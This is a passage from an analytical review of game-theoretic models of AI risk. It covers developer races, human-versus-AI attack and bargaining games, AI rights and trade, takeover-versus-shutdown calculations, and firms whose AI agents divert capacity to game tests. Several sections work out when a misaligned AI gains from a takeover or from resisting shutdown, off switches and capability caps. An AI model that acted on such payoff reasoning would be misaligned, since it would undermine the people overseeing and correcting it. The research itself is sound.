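| **50%** | 7 | 52 |
| **0%** | 12 | 102 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the first. A large enough disaster will deter a state if there is even a 10% chance that its rival will also hold back. The last row matches the formula that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives for a nuclear standoff, where waiting means survival.

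The suicide region therefore looks like an assurance game in which each state expects the other to deploy. If AGI is worth 6, a state that is sure its rival will wait gets 0 by waiting and −3 by deploying, so it waits. A state that is sure its rival will deploy tries to deploy first.

The paper defends its assumption by arguing that the race has already started, so the rival will accelerate by default. This argument is more convincing near the end of a race than at the beginning. After a single, decisive deployment, there is no later round in which to punish a state that broke an agreement, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms always have future profits at stake. The paper accepts that a leader would become more careful if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was years from AGI. But as the rival got closer, the same monitoring could set off a final sprint.

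### Turning a dilemma into an assurance game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), makes the change from one type of game to another explicit. In its one-shot model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* because of the added danger.

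Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 2 on average, and pays *c*. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game, which the paper calls a coordination game, if *c* is larger. In this example, the countries can sustain mutual restraint once the cost of the danger is above 2.

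Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large *c* becomes. Once its rival has accelerated, a country incurs *c* whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too and improve its chances of winning. *c* cancels out of the decision, as in the suicide-region model, but here only when the rival is already racing. This result assumes that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. If the second added to the danger, a country could have reason to hold back even against a racing rival. The paper lists this among the assumptions worth relaxing.

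They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* the interim return when both countries are cautious, and *F* the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country must stick to one strategy throughout, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*)((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

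With the numbers above and *c* at 1, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, players can still sustain caution if it earns them enough more per round than acceleration. The required difference is 0.11 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 1 when the chance is 50%, so cooperation would be hardest when AGI is close. Caution may not earn more before AGI arrives, since faster progress might also bring in more money.

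Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. A catastrophe can be much worse than a rival's victory in this model, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it was never worse when enmity was at its maximum.

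The model also includes technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes the more capable state less certain to win. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give the following minimum values of *C*.

| | For a stable mutual pause | For pausing even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1** | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| ***W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2** | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| ***W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1** | 0.81 | 5.91 |

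In the first row, a mutual pause is stable if the loss from a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as large as the gain from winning. When this ratio is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in an assurance game. Above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does. This never happens in the RAND model, but it happens here because only the winner's precautions matter. A state that pauses might still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe.

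When the states are unequal, one can pause while the other races. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and the leader wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader already has a good chance of winning and does not want to risk a catastrophe, while the laggard has little chance unless it cuts corners. A treaty would then have to offer the laggard something besides the leader's restraint.

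Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about losing control of AI is rising. They cite opinion polls, open letters, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the creation of government safety institutes. These are decent evidence of the direction of opinion. But the model's prediction depends on how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be, and these sources don't show whether that ratio is one, two or nine.

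### Splitting up the incentive to race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates how much of the pressure to race comes from the prize and how much comes from ignoring the harm to others. In its model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Going more slowly gives safety research more time, so each extra month usually lowers the total hazard.

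The model measures the incentive to race by how large that reduction must be before a lab accepts another month of delay. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which just covers the cost of receiving their profits later. A lab acting alone demands about 8.3 points, made up of three parts:

- The cost of later profits accounts for 0.25 points.
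- The harm to other labs accounts for 0.5 points. Each lab creates a third of the danger and counts only its own share of the resulting loss, so the reduction has to be three times as large to persuade it.
- The contest for the commercial prize accounts for 7.5 points, because a lab that arrives later is less likely to win.

The paper then removes the last two parts, separately and together.

| | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
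|---|---|---|
| **Labs race** | 18 months | 75% |
| **Each lab counts all the harm from its own research** | 37 months | 33% |
| **Speed does not affect who wins the prize** | 55 months | 12% |
| **One rule binds every lab** | 69 months | 6% |

Labs take more risk when racing than under a common rule because they are in a contest and because each ignores part of the harm it causes. The share of this gap in risk that the contest explains depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If the labs already count all the harm they cause, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%. The causes reinforce each other, since a lab that counts only a third of the harm gives the benefits of speed three times as much weight relative to that harm.

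These percentages rest on assumptions, not measurements of real labs. The 75% risk and the 18-month race come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 points are therefore the remainder after subtracting the other two parts. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%. The safer conclusion is that neither cause alone produces such a fast race in this model.

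If one lab alone slows to the pace that the common rule would set, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do better because each can speed up again if the other cheats. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole race, so they cannot make their restraint depend on anyone else's.

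Safety requirements that don't limit speed also lose part of their effect. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. The paper models greater safety effort by raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The risk falls to 54%, but the labs also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower the risk to about 4%.

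If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would in theory slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that publication takes time in practice, that labs would keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would benefit too.

In all these models, delay reduces the danger only by giving safety work more time. None includes an AI that changes the timing of a takeover attempt in response to a pause.

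### How people play a repeated race

The restraint in these models depends on how players respond to danger and to each other. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, introduced in the previous section, offers some evidence about both. They recruited participants online and told them to act as competing technology companies. After five rounds, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who advanced further won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

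In each round, a player also earned 2.4 points for an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, and 2 against an unsafe one. A safe choice earned 1 point against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development. A setback wiped out everything that player had earned.

Two players who always chose safe development could expect about 59 points each in an average race. If both always chose unsafe development, they could expect about 61 points each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60%, and 7 when it was 90%. Yet the average frequency of unsafe choices differed by only 0.03 standard deviations between the 60% and 90% groups. It was about a third of a standard deviation higher in the 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing that people were not playing as predicted.

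The researchers also analysed a simplified version of the game with four strategies. They found that always choosing unsafe development is an equilibrium at 10% and 60%, but at 90% the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the opponent. Behaviour should therefore have changed most between 60% and 90%, but it hardly changed between those two conditions.

The evidence that players copied each other is stronger, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions from 172 pairs, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had moved unsafely. Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless throughout. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, the estimated odds ratio for a player who had just chosen safely was 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance. A similar analysis without that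 allowance gave 1.9.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by 26% if the analysis included the player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and by 21% if it did not (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead appeared slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers had not planned any of these tests of race position before collecting the data, so another experiment would need to confirm the effect before anyone based a policy for lagging developers on it.

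## The AI as a counterpart: humanity facing one AI

In the first section's example, an AI attempted a takeover once its developers began replacing systems more quickly, even though their safety effort had not changed. The best argument for modeling the AI as a player is that the same could happen with any AI that reasons strategically, predicting what others will do and planning accordingly.

In the race models, a law could reduce the danger only by getting developers to slow down or take more precautions. If the AI is a player, a law can also change the danger by changing what the AI expects, even if its abilities, training and safeguards stay the same.

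Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a series of small games to work out which laws would protect people. They conclude that people would be safer if advanced AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, a result they call surprising.

### Which AI systems the argument covers

The argument applies to AI systems that meet three conditions: their goals conflict with people's goals, they reason strategically, and they are moderately powerful.

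Salib and Goldstein illustrate conflicting goals with an AI that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for hitting balloons along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same balloons, instead of finishing the race. A more capable AI with an equally useless goal would compete with people for computers and electricity, and its owner would want to replace it with a system that did its job. An AI that could not reason strategically would not foresee being replaced, so the owner could simply switch it off.

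The condition on power excludes an AI that people can reliably control whatever its goals, because it gains nothing by attacking them. It also excludes an AI that could reliably overpower humanity with little loss to itself, because no law would restrain it. A moderately powerful AI has roughly human abilities, with a wide margin on either side. It has some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk by trying.

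### Why both sides attack under present law

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete it, retrain it or put it to any lawful work, and the police and courts would take the owner's side if the AI resisted. An owner has good reason to use these powers, because an AI whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%.

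Salib and Goldstein give humans and the AI two actions each, "attack" and "ignore". A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control, so a software company that routinely replaces an old product with a new one counts as attacking. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. When either side attacks, it tries to disable the other permanently, because a partial attack would invite retaliation. The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

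| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that developers A and B faced over racing. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1000 each, although they would get 3000 each if they left each other alone.

Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein derive that order from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used, fighting destroys some of the resources at stake, striking first is better than defending, and two attacks destroy more than one does.

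The result depends heavily on the claim that attacking a peaceful opponent is better than leaving it alone. If an attack were likely to fail, or to ruin most of what the attacker wanted, its payoff might be 2500 instead of 5000. The game would then be an assurance game, which Salib and Goldstein accept as another possible model. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. We can therefore learn more from their games about which laws would work in a bad situation than about how likely that situation is.

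### Why threats and a bare right to exist fail

The law usually deals with dangerous actors by threatening to punish them, but an AI that expects deletion or retraining however well it behaves has nothing left to lose. In the takeover inequality from the first section, punishment lowers *F*, the AI's payoff from a failed attempt, and *F* is already about as low as it can go. So the law has to offer the AI something that raises its outside option, *O*.

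One obvious offer to the AI is a right not to be switched off or given new goals. The owner could still decide how the AI spends its time, so Salib and Goldstein rename the human action "exploit" in this version of their model. A legal penalty deters owners from the worst treatment, which raises the AI's payoff from obeying.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
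| **AI obeys** | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI, whether it obeys or attacks. The AI expects this and obeys, because it then gets 1500 by obeying and only 1000 by attacking. The equilibrium is peaceful, but humans are safe only as long as they exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could gain 5000 by attacking them.

It is also fragile. The AI must get more than 1000 to obey, and humans must get more than 3000 to prefer exploiting the AI to ignoring it. Together they need more than 4000, and in this example they have 5000 to divide. If the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent in the original game were 3999 instead of 5000, that game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would satisfy both sides, so the right could not prevent an attack.

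Even where a suitable division exists, the AI may not believe that the right will last. Everything it gains under the right comes at the humans' expense, so they always have a reason to take the right away. If the AI expects them to do so, it faces the same situation as in the first game.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and the AI make ordinary commercial contracts. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time that it could use for its own goal. A contract not to attack each other would not solve the problem, because a successful attack would leave nobody able to sue and perhaps no court to hear the case.

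Without enforcement, each such exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma. A buyer who already has the vaccine does better by not paying, and an AI that already has the computing time does better by not delivering. If courts enforce the contract, whoever breaks it has to pay damages. The next table again gives the AI's payoff first.

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the bargain** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
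| **Only the AI keeps it** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Only humans keep it** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Neither keeps it** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the bargain is enforced, both sides do best by keeping it. The AI also needs property rights, since otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. And it needs the right to sue anyone who damages it, since otherwise a customer could threaten it instead of making it an offer.

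One trade is worth only 3, far less than the 5000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5001. If trade goes on for at least that long, the choice between trading and attacking looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5000 | over 5000, over 5000 |

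The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. How much trust the two sides need depends on the value of trade. If the whole series of trades is worth *T*, the AI should trade only if it thinks the probability that humans will trade too is above

1000/(*T* − 4000)

At *T* = 5001, it has to be 99.9% sure. At 6000 it needs only a 50% chance, and at 10,000 only one chance in six. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains to be enormous, in which case a little trust would be enough.

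They leave out discounting, which gives future gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only for very patient players. If each trade counts for *δ* times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is above 5000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. The most a player can discount the future and still meet this condition is about 20% a year if it trades once a day, or about 3% a year if it trades once a week.

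The risk that trade will end makes future trade worth less, just as impatience does. An AI that saw a 0.1% chance of deletion before each new trade would value the whole series at about 3000, and would do better to attack. The rights therefore have to be very secure. Salib and Goldstein also specify that nobody can know which trade will be the last, since a known end would give each side a reason to attack just before it.

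Once an AI has property and customers, a court could fine it or ban it from a line of business, and could match the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would still deny AI systems some rights that people have. An AI with a right to improve or copy itself could quickly become too powerful for the deal to hold, and one with a broad right to privacy could hide its abilities.

They also cite evidence that trade makes violence between people less likely. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general mechanism, but neither group was about to become many times more capable than the other.

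### War as a failure to agree

A change in the balance of power is central to Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies a theory of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. The theory tries to explain why wars happen at all. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose humans and an AI are in conflict over resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.4, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the AI and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to humans. Any agreement that gives the AI between 0.3 and 0.5, and humans the rest, is better for both than war.

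They might still fight if they disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks its chance is 0.7 while humans think it is 0.4, the AI demands at least 0.6 and humans offer at most 0.5. In this example, no agreement is possible once the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 0.2, the two sides' combined losses from a war.

Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree widely about each side's chances in a war. Scores on multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to how an AI would fare, and humans and AI have never fought a war to learn from. People may also assume that an AI will always be a docile tool, and each side has a reason to bluff about its strength. Better measurement of AI capabilities would help reduce the disagreement.

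Measurement does not solve the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.8. War will then be worth 0.7 to the AI, so humans will be able to keep at most 0.3, whereas they can expect 0.5 if they fight now. The AI could promise never to demand more than half, and both sides would be better off if it kept the promise, but nothing would force it to do so once it was stronger. Humans therefore have a reason to attack first, and the AI, foreseeing this, has a reason to attack before they do.

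Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift. He thinks AI could produce unusually large and sudden shifts, because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as developers train larger systems and AI can help improve AI.

The speed of the shift matters because the AI can offer humans more while it is still weak. Suppose it let them keep everything until the shift, and that this period accounts for a fraction *w* of all that is at stake. Peace would then be worth at most *w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) to humans, compared with 0.5 from war. They should accept if *w* is at least two sevenths, or about 29%. If the shift comes so soon that *w* is smaller, humans do better by fighting, even if the AI would let them keep everything until then.

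The size of the shift also matters. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.6, humans could still keep up to 0.5 later and would have no reason to fight now. This supports Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities. However, an AI would probably resist a cap, because the cap determines who will be stronger. It would probably also resist an off switch, because agreeing to one would give up some of the power it would need to enforce the rest of the deal.

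Goldstein also worries about how far a war would spread. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by respecting an obvious boundary, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. These limits tend to work when each side has something similar to protect. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could at least be fought over a border.

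### When no peaceful equilibrium exists

Salib and Goldstein take the payoff from an attack as given. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculates that payoff from the AI's patience and its chance of being shut down.

In each period, the AI earns a reward *r* if it is running. As long as humans remain in control, they shut it down with probability *p* per period, after which it earns nothing. The AI can instead take over, which costs it *C* and one period's reward but removes the threat of shutdown for good. If it gives each period *δ* times the weight of the one before, the two options are worth

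peace: *r*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *p*))

takeover: *δr*/(1 − *δ*) − *C*

Under Saklakov's criterion, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if the AI values takeover at least as much as peace. Humans who trusted such an AI would lose control to it, so they would try to shut it down first. If the AI values peace more, humans can trust it and it has no reason to betray them. Peace is still not guaranteed, because in Saklakov's account this is an assurance game, in which mutual attack is also an equilibrium.

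(When the two options are worth exactly the same, peace still meets the usual definition of an equilibrium, since the AI would gain nothing by attacking. Saklakov rules it out because the slightest change could tip the balance.)

The next table applies these formulas to several cases. The last column gives the AI's loss from a takeover, in periods of reward, above which it prefers peace.

| Weight on the next period | Chance of shutdown per period | Cost needed to deter takeover |
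|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 10% | 89.8 |
| **0.99** | 1% | 48.8 |
| **0.99** | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| **0.9** | 10% | 3.7 |
| **0.5** | 50% | None |

A patient AI is much harder to deter than an impatient one because it gives more weight to its future. The first three rows show that if humans cut the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period, the cost needed to deter the same AI falls by more than four fifths. Faster replacement of AI systems, which lowered the outside option in the first section, raises *p* here.

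The model treats *p* as fixed, although humans choose it. If they become afraid of the AI and shut systems down more readily, they give the AI more reason to attack, which justifies their fear. The model also assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, which makes the AI look more dangerous than it would be if it could fail.

We can relax this second assumption with the takeover inequality. With *δ* at 0.99, *p* at 1%, *r* at 1 and no other cost, success is worth 99 to the AI, and peace is worth about 50. If failure is worth 0, the AI attempts a takeover only when its chance of success is above 51%. Monitoring that kept the chance below that level would make peace possible without changing the AI's goals.

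Trade could have the same effect by making peace more rewarding. In this example, the AI would prefer peace even to a free and certain takeover if trading with humans let it earn about twice as much per period as it could alone. The main dispute about Salib and Goldstein's proposal is whether humans could keep offering that much.

### What happens when the AI no longer needs people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* argues that trade will not protect people indefinitely. Its central quantity is the AI's independence, *θ*, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. Human cooperation adds the remaining 1 − *θ*, so an AI that does not care about people will give up at most that fraction of the available resources to keep them working.

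People may also have leverage because they could damage the AI if negotiations failed. Let *k* be this damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, and let *h* be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them that well off only if

*h* < 1 − *θ* + *k*

Suppose people need 20% of resources and cannot threaten any damage. An AI that could produce 70% of its output alone would give up to 30% to people, so a deal can benefit both sides. If it could produce 90% alone, it would give up at most 10%, which is too little. People would then need to be able to threaten damage worth more than another 10% of its output. That becomes harder as the AI grows more productive, because the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of its output.

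Salib and Goldstein anticipate part of this objection with the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why you can benefit from hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein argue that a more capable AI would lose more by doing such chores itself, so trade with people could become more valuable as AI improves.

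Salib and Goldstein accept that whether an AI would do better to employ people depends on what it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI short of energy might do better to cut off people's supply than to employ them. Salib and Goldstein hope that a powerful AI would remove such a shortage, perhaps by developing nuclear fusion.

The mutualism paper replies that comparative advantage shows only that human help is worth something. For people to be as well off as before, their help has to be worth more than the share they need. Horses could still do useful work after the tractor arrived, but most of the US horse and mule population disappeared. Greater AI capability does not help in itself. An AI that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from human help, but it could also produce ten times as much alone, so the fraction it is willing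 to give up stays the same.

This reply seems right, but it does not settle how long trade can protect people, because the share they need could also fall. In the formula the paper uses for its calculations, if AI makes resources 20 times as productive in human hands, people need only a twentieth as much to be as well off as before. A deal could then work until the AI was 95% independent, provided a twentieth was also enough to keep people working. The paper's answer is that people will always need some land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only so far. Neither side estimates how quickly human needs will fall or AI will become independent.

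The two sides also use different standards of success. Salib and Goldstein want to prevent a catastrophic war. The mutualism paper's standard is whether people end up better off than they were before AI, which a peace agreement may not achieve. In the bargaining example, humans have everything before the AI exists, but once its chance of winning a war has risen to 0.8, they would accept any share above 0.1 to avoid one.

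The two sides partly agree on timing. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights before AI systems become moderately powerful, and perhaps as soon as the systems can use those rights to their own benefit. Humans would give something up by granting rights early, because they could otherwise take all the value of a weak AI's work. That sacrifice would give later systems a reason to believe that humans intend to cooperate. The mutualism paper also favours early commitments, because people will have less to bargain with later.

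But early rights mainly make the humans' promise believable, while in the bargaining example it is the AI's promise that fails. To address this, Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, so that an attack would still harm the attacker. In the mutualism paper's terms, these measures slow the growth of *θ* and keep *k* high. They work only while someone can enforce them. If people no longer can, enforcement must come from another AI, whose own goals then matter, or from a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

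Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become unbeatable. They think rights are still more likely to help, because conflict is practically certain without them. That near-certainty depends on the first game being a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would win 60% of wars against a moderately powerful AI and none against an unbeatable one, and that rights prevent war unless the AI becomes unbeatable. If war is certain without rights, granting them helps as long as the AI has less than a 40% chance of becoming unbeatable. If war without rights is only 50% likely, people already have an 80% chance of avoiding defeat, and rights help only if the AI's chance of becoming unbeatable is below 20%.

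The best argument for AI rights is that they could give people more time to work on alignment. The mutualism paper finds that once people have no leverage, only an AI that cares about them will keep them as well off as before. If the AI can always use more resources, the alignment required approaches perfection as the AI becomes more capable. An AI whose goals can be satisfied with limited resources might leave people alone even if it cared little about them, so the paper also recommends using the time to learn how to build such systems.

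### Humanity as a single player

All these games treat humanity as one decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Salib and Goldstein defend this as standard practice in the study of war, where a model often represents a whole country as one player. They add that the AI side might really be a single actor, since millions of copies with the same goal could coordinate closely.

The simplification fits people less well. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. Their tables leave out this conflict of interest because they combine the company and everyone else into one player.

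These games also leave out rivalry between developers. No company cuts its precautions because a competitor is catching up, and no AI can seek a better deal from one developer by threatening to help another. We can use the games to study how people should treat a misaligned AI, but not whether companies in a race would treat it as people had agreed.

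## The AI as a self-interested delegate inside a firm

The games between humanity and an AI leave out the company that runs the AI and the market in which that company sells. Some economists instead model a firm in a market. The firm gives computing power to an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) whose aims differ from the owner's. On this view, a misaligned AI resembles an employee who spends part of the workday on something other than the job.

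In what economists call a principal-agent problem, a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent that has different aims and that the principal cannot fully observe. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), this is the usual name in economics, law and political science for what AI researchers call the value alignment problem. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that AI agents fit the theory because their goals can conflict with their supervisor's and they hold information the supervisor lacks. The theory distinguishes moral hazard, which arises when the principal cannot see what the agent does once it has the job, from adverse selection, which arises when the principal cannot see what kind of agent it is hiring.

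Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold miner whose finds are worth either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the better result from one third to two thirds, but the employer cannot see how hard the miner works. On a fixed wage, the miner takes it easy. With a $100 bonus for the better result, the miner expects about $67 extra by working hard and $33 by taking it easy. In this example, that difference is just enough to make hard work worthwhile, and the employer's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

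The bonus works because the miner wants money. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems property partly so that people had something to offer them. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pinter (2026) works out how far market prices alone would restrain an AI whose owner can offer it nothing.

### An AI with two aims

The economy in Pinter's basic model consists of many small, identical firms, which we can think of as software companies. Each has AI capacity *A*. Its AI spends an amount *b* on an unauthorised task, such as gaming its performance tests, and the remaining *A* − *b* on useful work. It chooses *b* to maximise

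*m*(*X*)Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

Here Π is the firm's profit, which depends on useful work, and *f*(*b*) is a "proxy score" that the AI values but the owner does not. The AI also values profit, perhaps because the firm's revenue pays for its computing power. *X* is the total capacity that AI agents divert across all firms, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profits that people can expect to keep, given the risk of disaster.

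The probability of a disaster is 1 − exp(−*ξX*), where *ξ* measures how quickly diversion makes the economy more dangerous. A disaster hits every firm and leaves people with a fraction *ρ* of their income. One firm's AI can endanger the others because its unauthorised actions may reach systems outside the firm. Pinter gives the example of OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

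The score is *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*<sub>0</sub>), so each extra unit of diversion adds less to it than the one before. The proxy weight *ψ* measures how misaligned the AI is, and *b*<sub>0</sub> sets how quickly the gains shrink. An AI that diverts anything does so up to the point where one more unit would cost it as much in expected profit as it would add to the score:

*m*(*X*)Π′ = *ψ*/(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*)

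where Π′ is the profit from one more unit of useful work. If Π′ is high enough, the left side is at least as large as the right even when *b* is zero, and the AI diverts nothing. A misaligned AI may therefore behave exactly as its owner wants.

### How wages restrain the AI

If every AI diverts more, firms have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers. The number of engineers is fixed, so wages fall until firms hire them all. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the AI a reason to return to work.

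In Pinter's main example, halving the useful capacity raises the profit from the last unit by 74%. That profit would rise by 59% even if wages stayed the same, because useful AI would be scarcer, so the fall in wages accounts for the smaller part of the restraint.

Pinter models what happens when AI takes over more tasks while installed capacity stays the same. When labour's share of income falls from 65% to 55%, wages restrain the AI less, but useful AI work becomes more valuable, and diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%. Output rises by about 5% and wages drop by about 11%. Diversion could rise again if firms responded by installing more AI.

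All of this requires the AI to know what its useful work is worth to the firm and to predict how many people the owner will hire. Engineers' wages would not change the behavior of an AI that games its tests regardless.

### The same firms, two levels of danger

The shared risk of disaster weakens this restraint. A disaster destroys profits but doesn't affect the AI's score, since an AI can get credit for a test today even if the software earns nothing tomorrow. An AI that expects others to divert a lot therefore expects less reward from useful work, and diverts more itself.

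Pinter proves that there is exactly one equilibrium if the probability of disaster is fixed. In the main example, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, each AI diverts about 1.4% of its capacity if that probability is fixed at zero and 87% if it is fixed at 98.7%. If the probability instead depends on what the AI agents do, the same economy has three equilibria. The next table shows how each one affects people, with output and income as percentages of what the economy would produce without diversion.

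| Capacity diverted | Probability of disaster | Output before any disaster | Income people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| **35%** | 83% | 92% | 16% |
| **87%** | 99% | 66% | 1.5% |

The middle equilibrium is a tipping point. If AI agents there expected slightly more diversion, they would increase their own by about 1.4 times as much, which would justify still higher expectations. In the other two equilibria they would respond by only 0.6 and 0.4 times as much, so small errors would die out. (This describes how expectations settle. The model does not explain how an economy would move from one equilibrium to another.)

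The firms in the top and bottom rows are identical in capacity, workers and the proxy weight of their AI, yet the probability of disaster is 14% in one row and 99% in the other. The risk functions in the race models assign one probability to each set of developers' choices, so they cannot represent this economy unless they also include what the AI agents expect each other to do. Pinter still uses a fixed rule for the disaster, but its input is the AI agents' choices instead of the developers'.

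The value of alignment work also depends on those expectations. Suppose better training lowers the proxy weight from 0.025 to 0.020 in this example. Diversion then falls from 6% to zero if AI agents expect little of it, but only from 89% to 84% if they expect a lot. The high-diversion equilibrium disappears only when the weight drops below about 0.0167.

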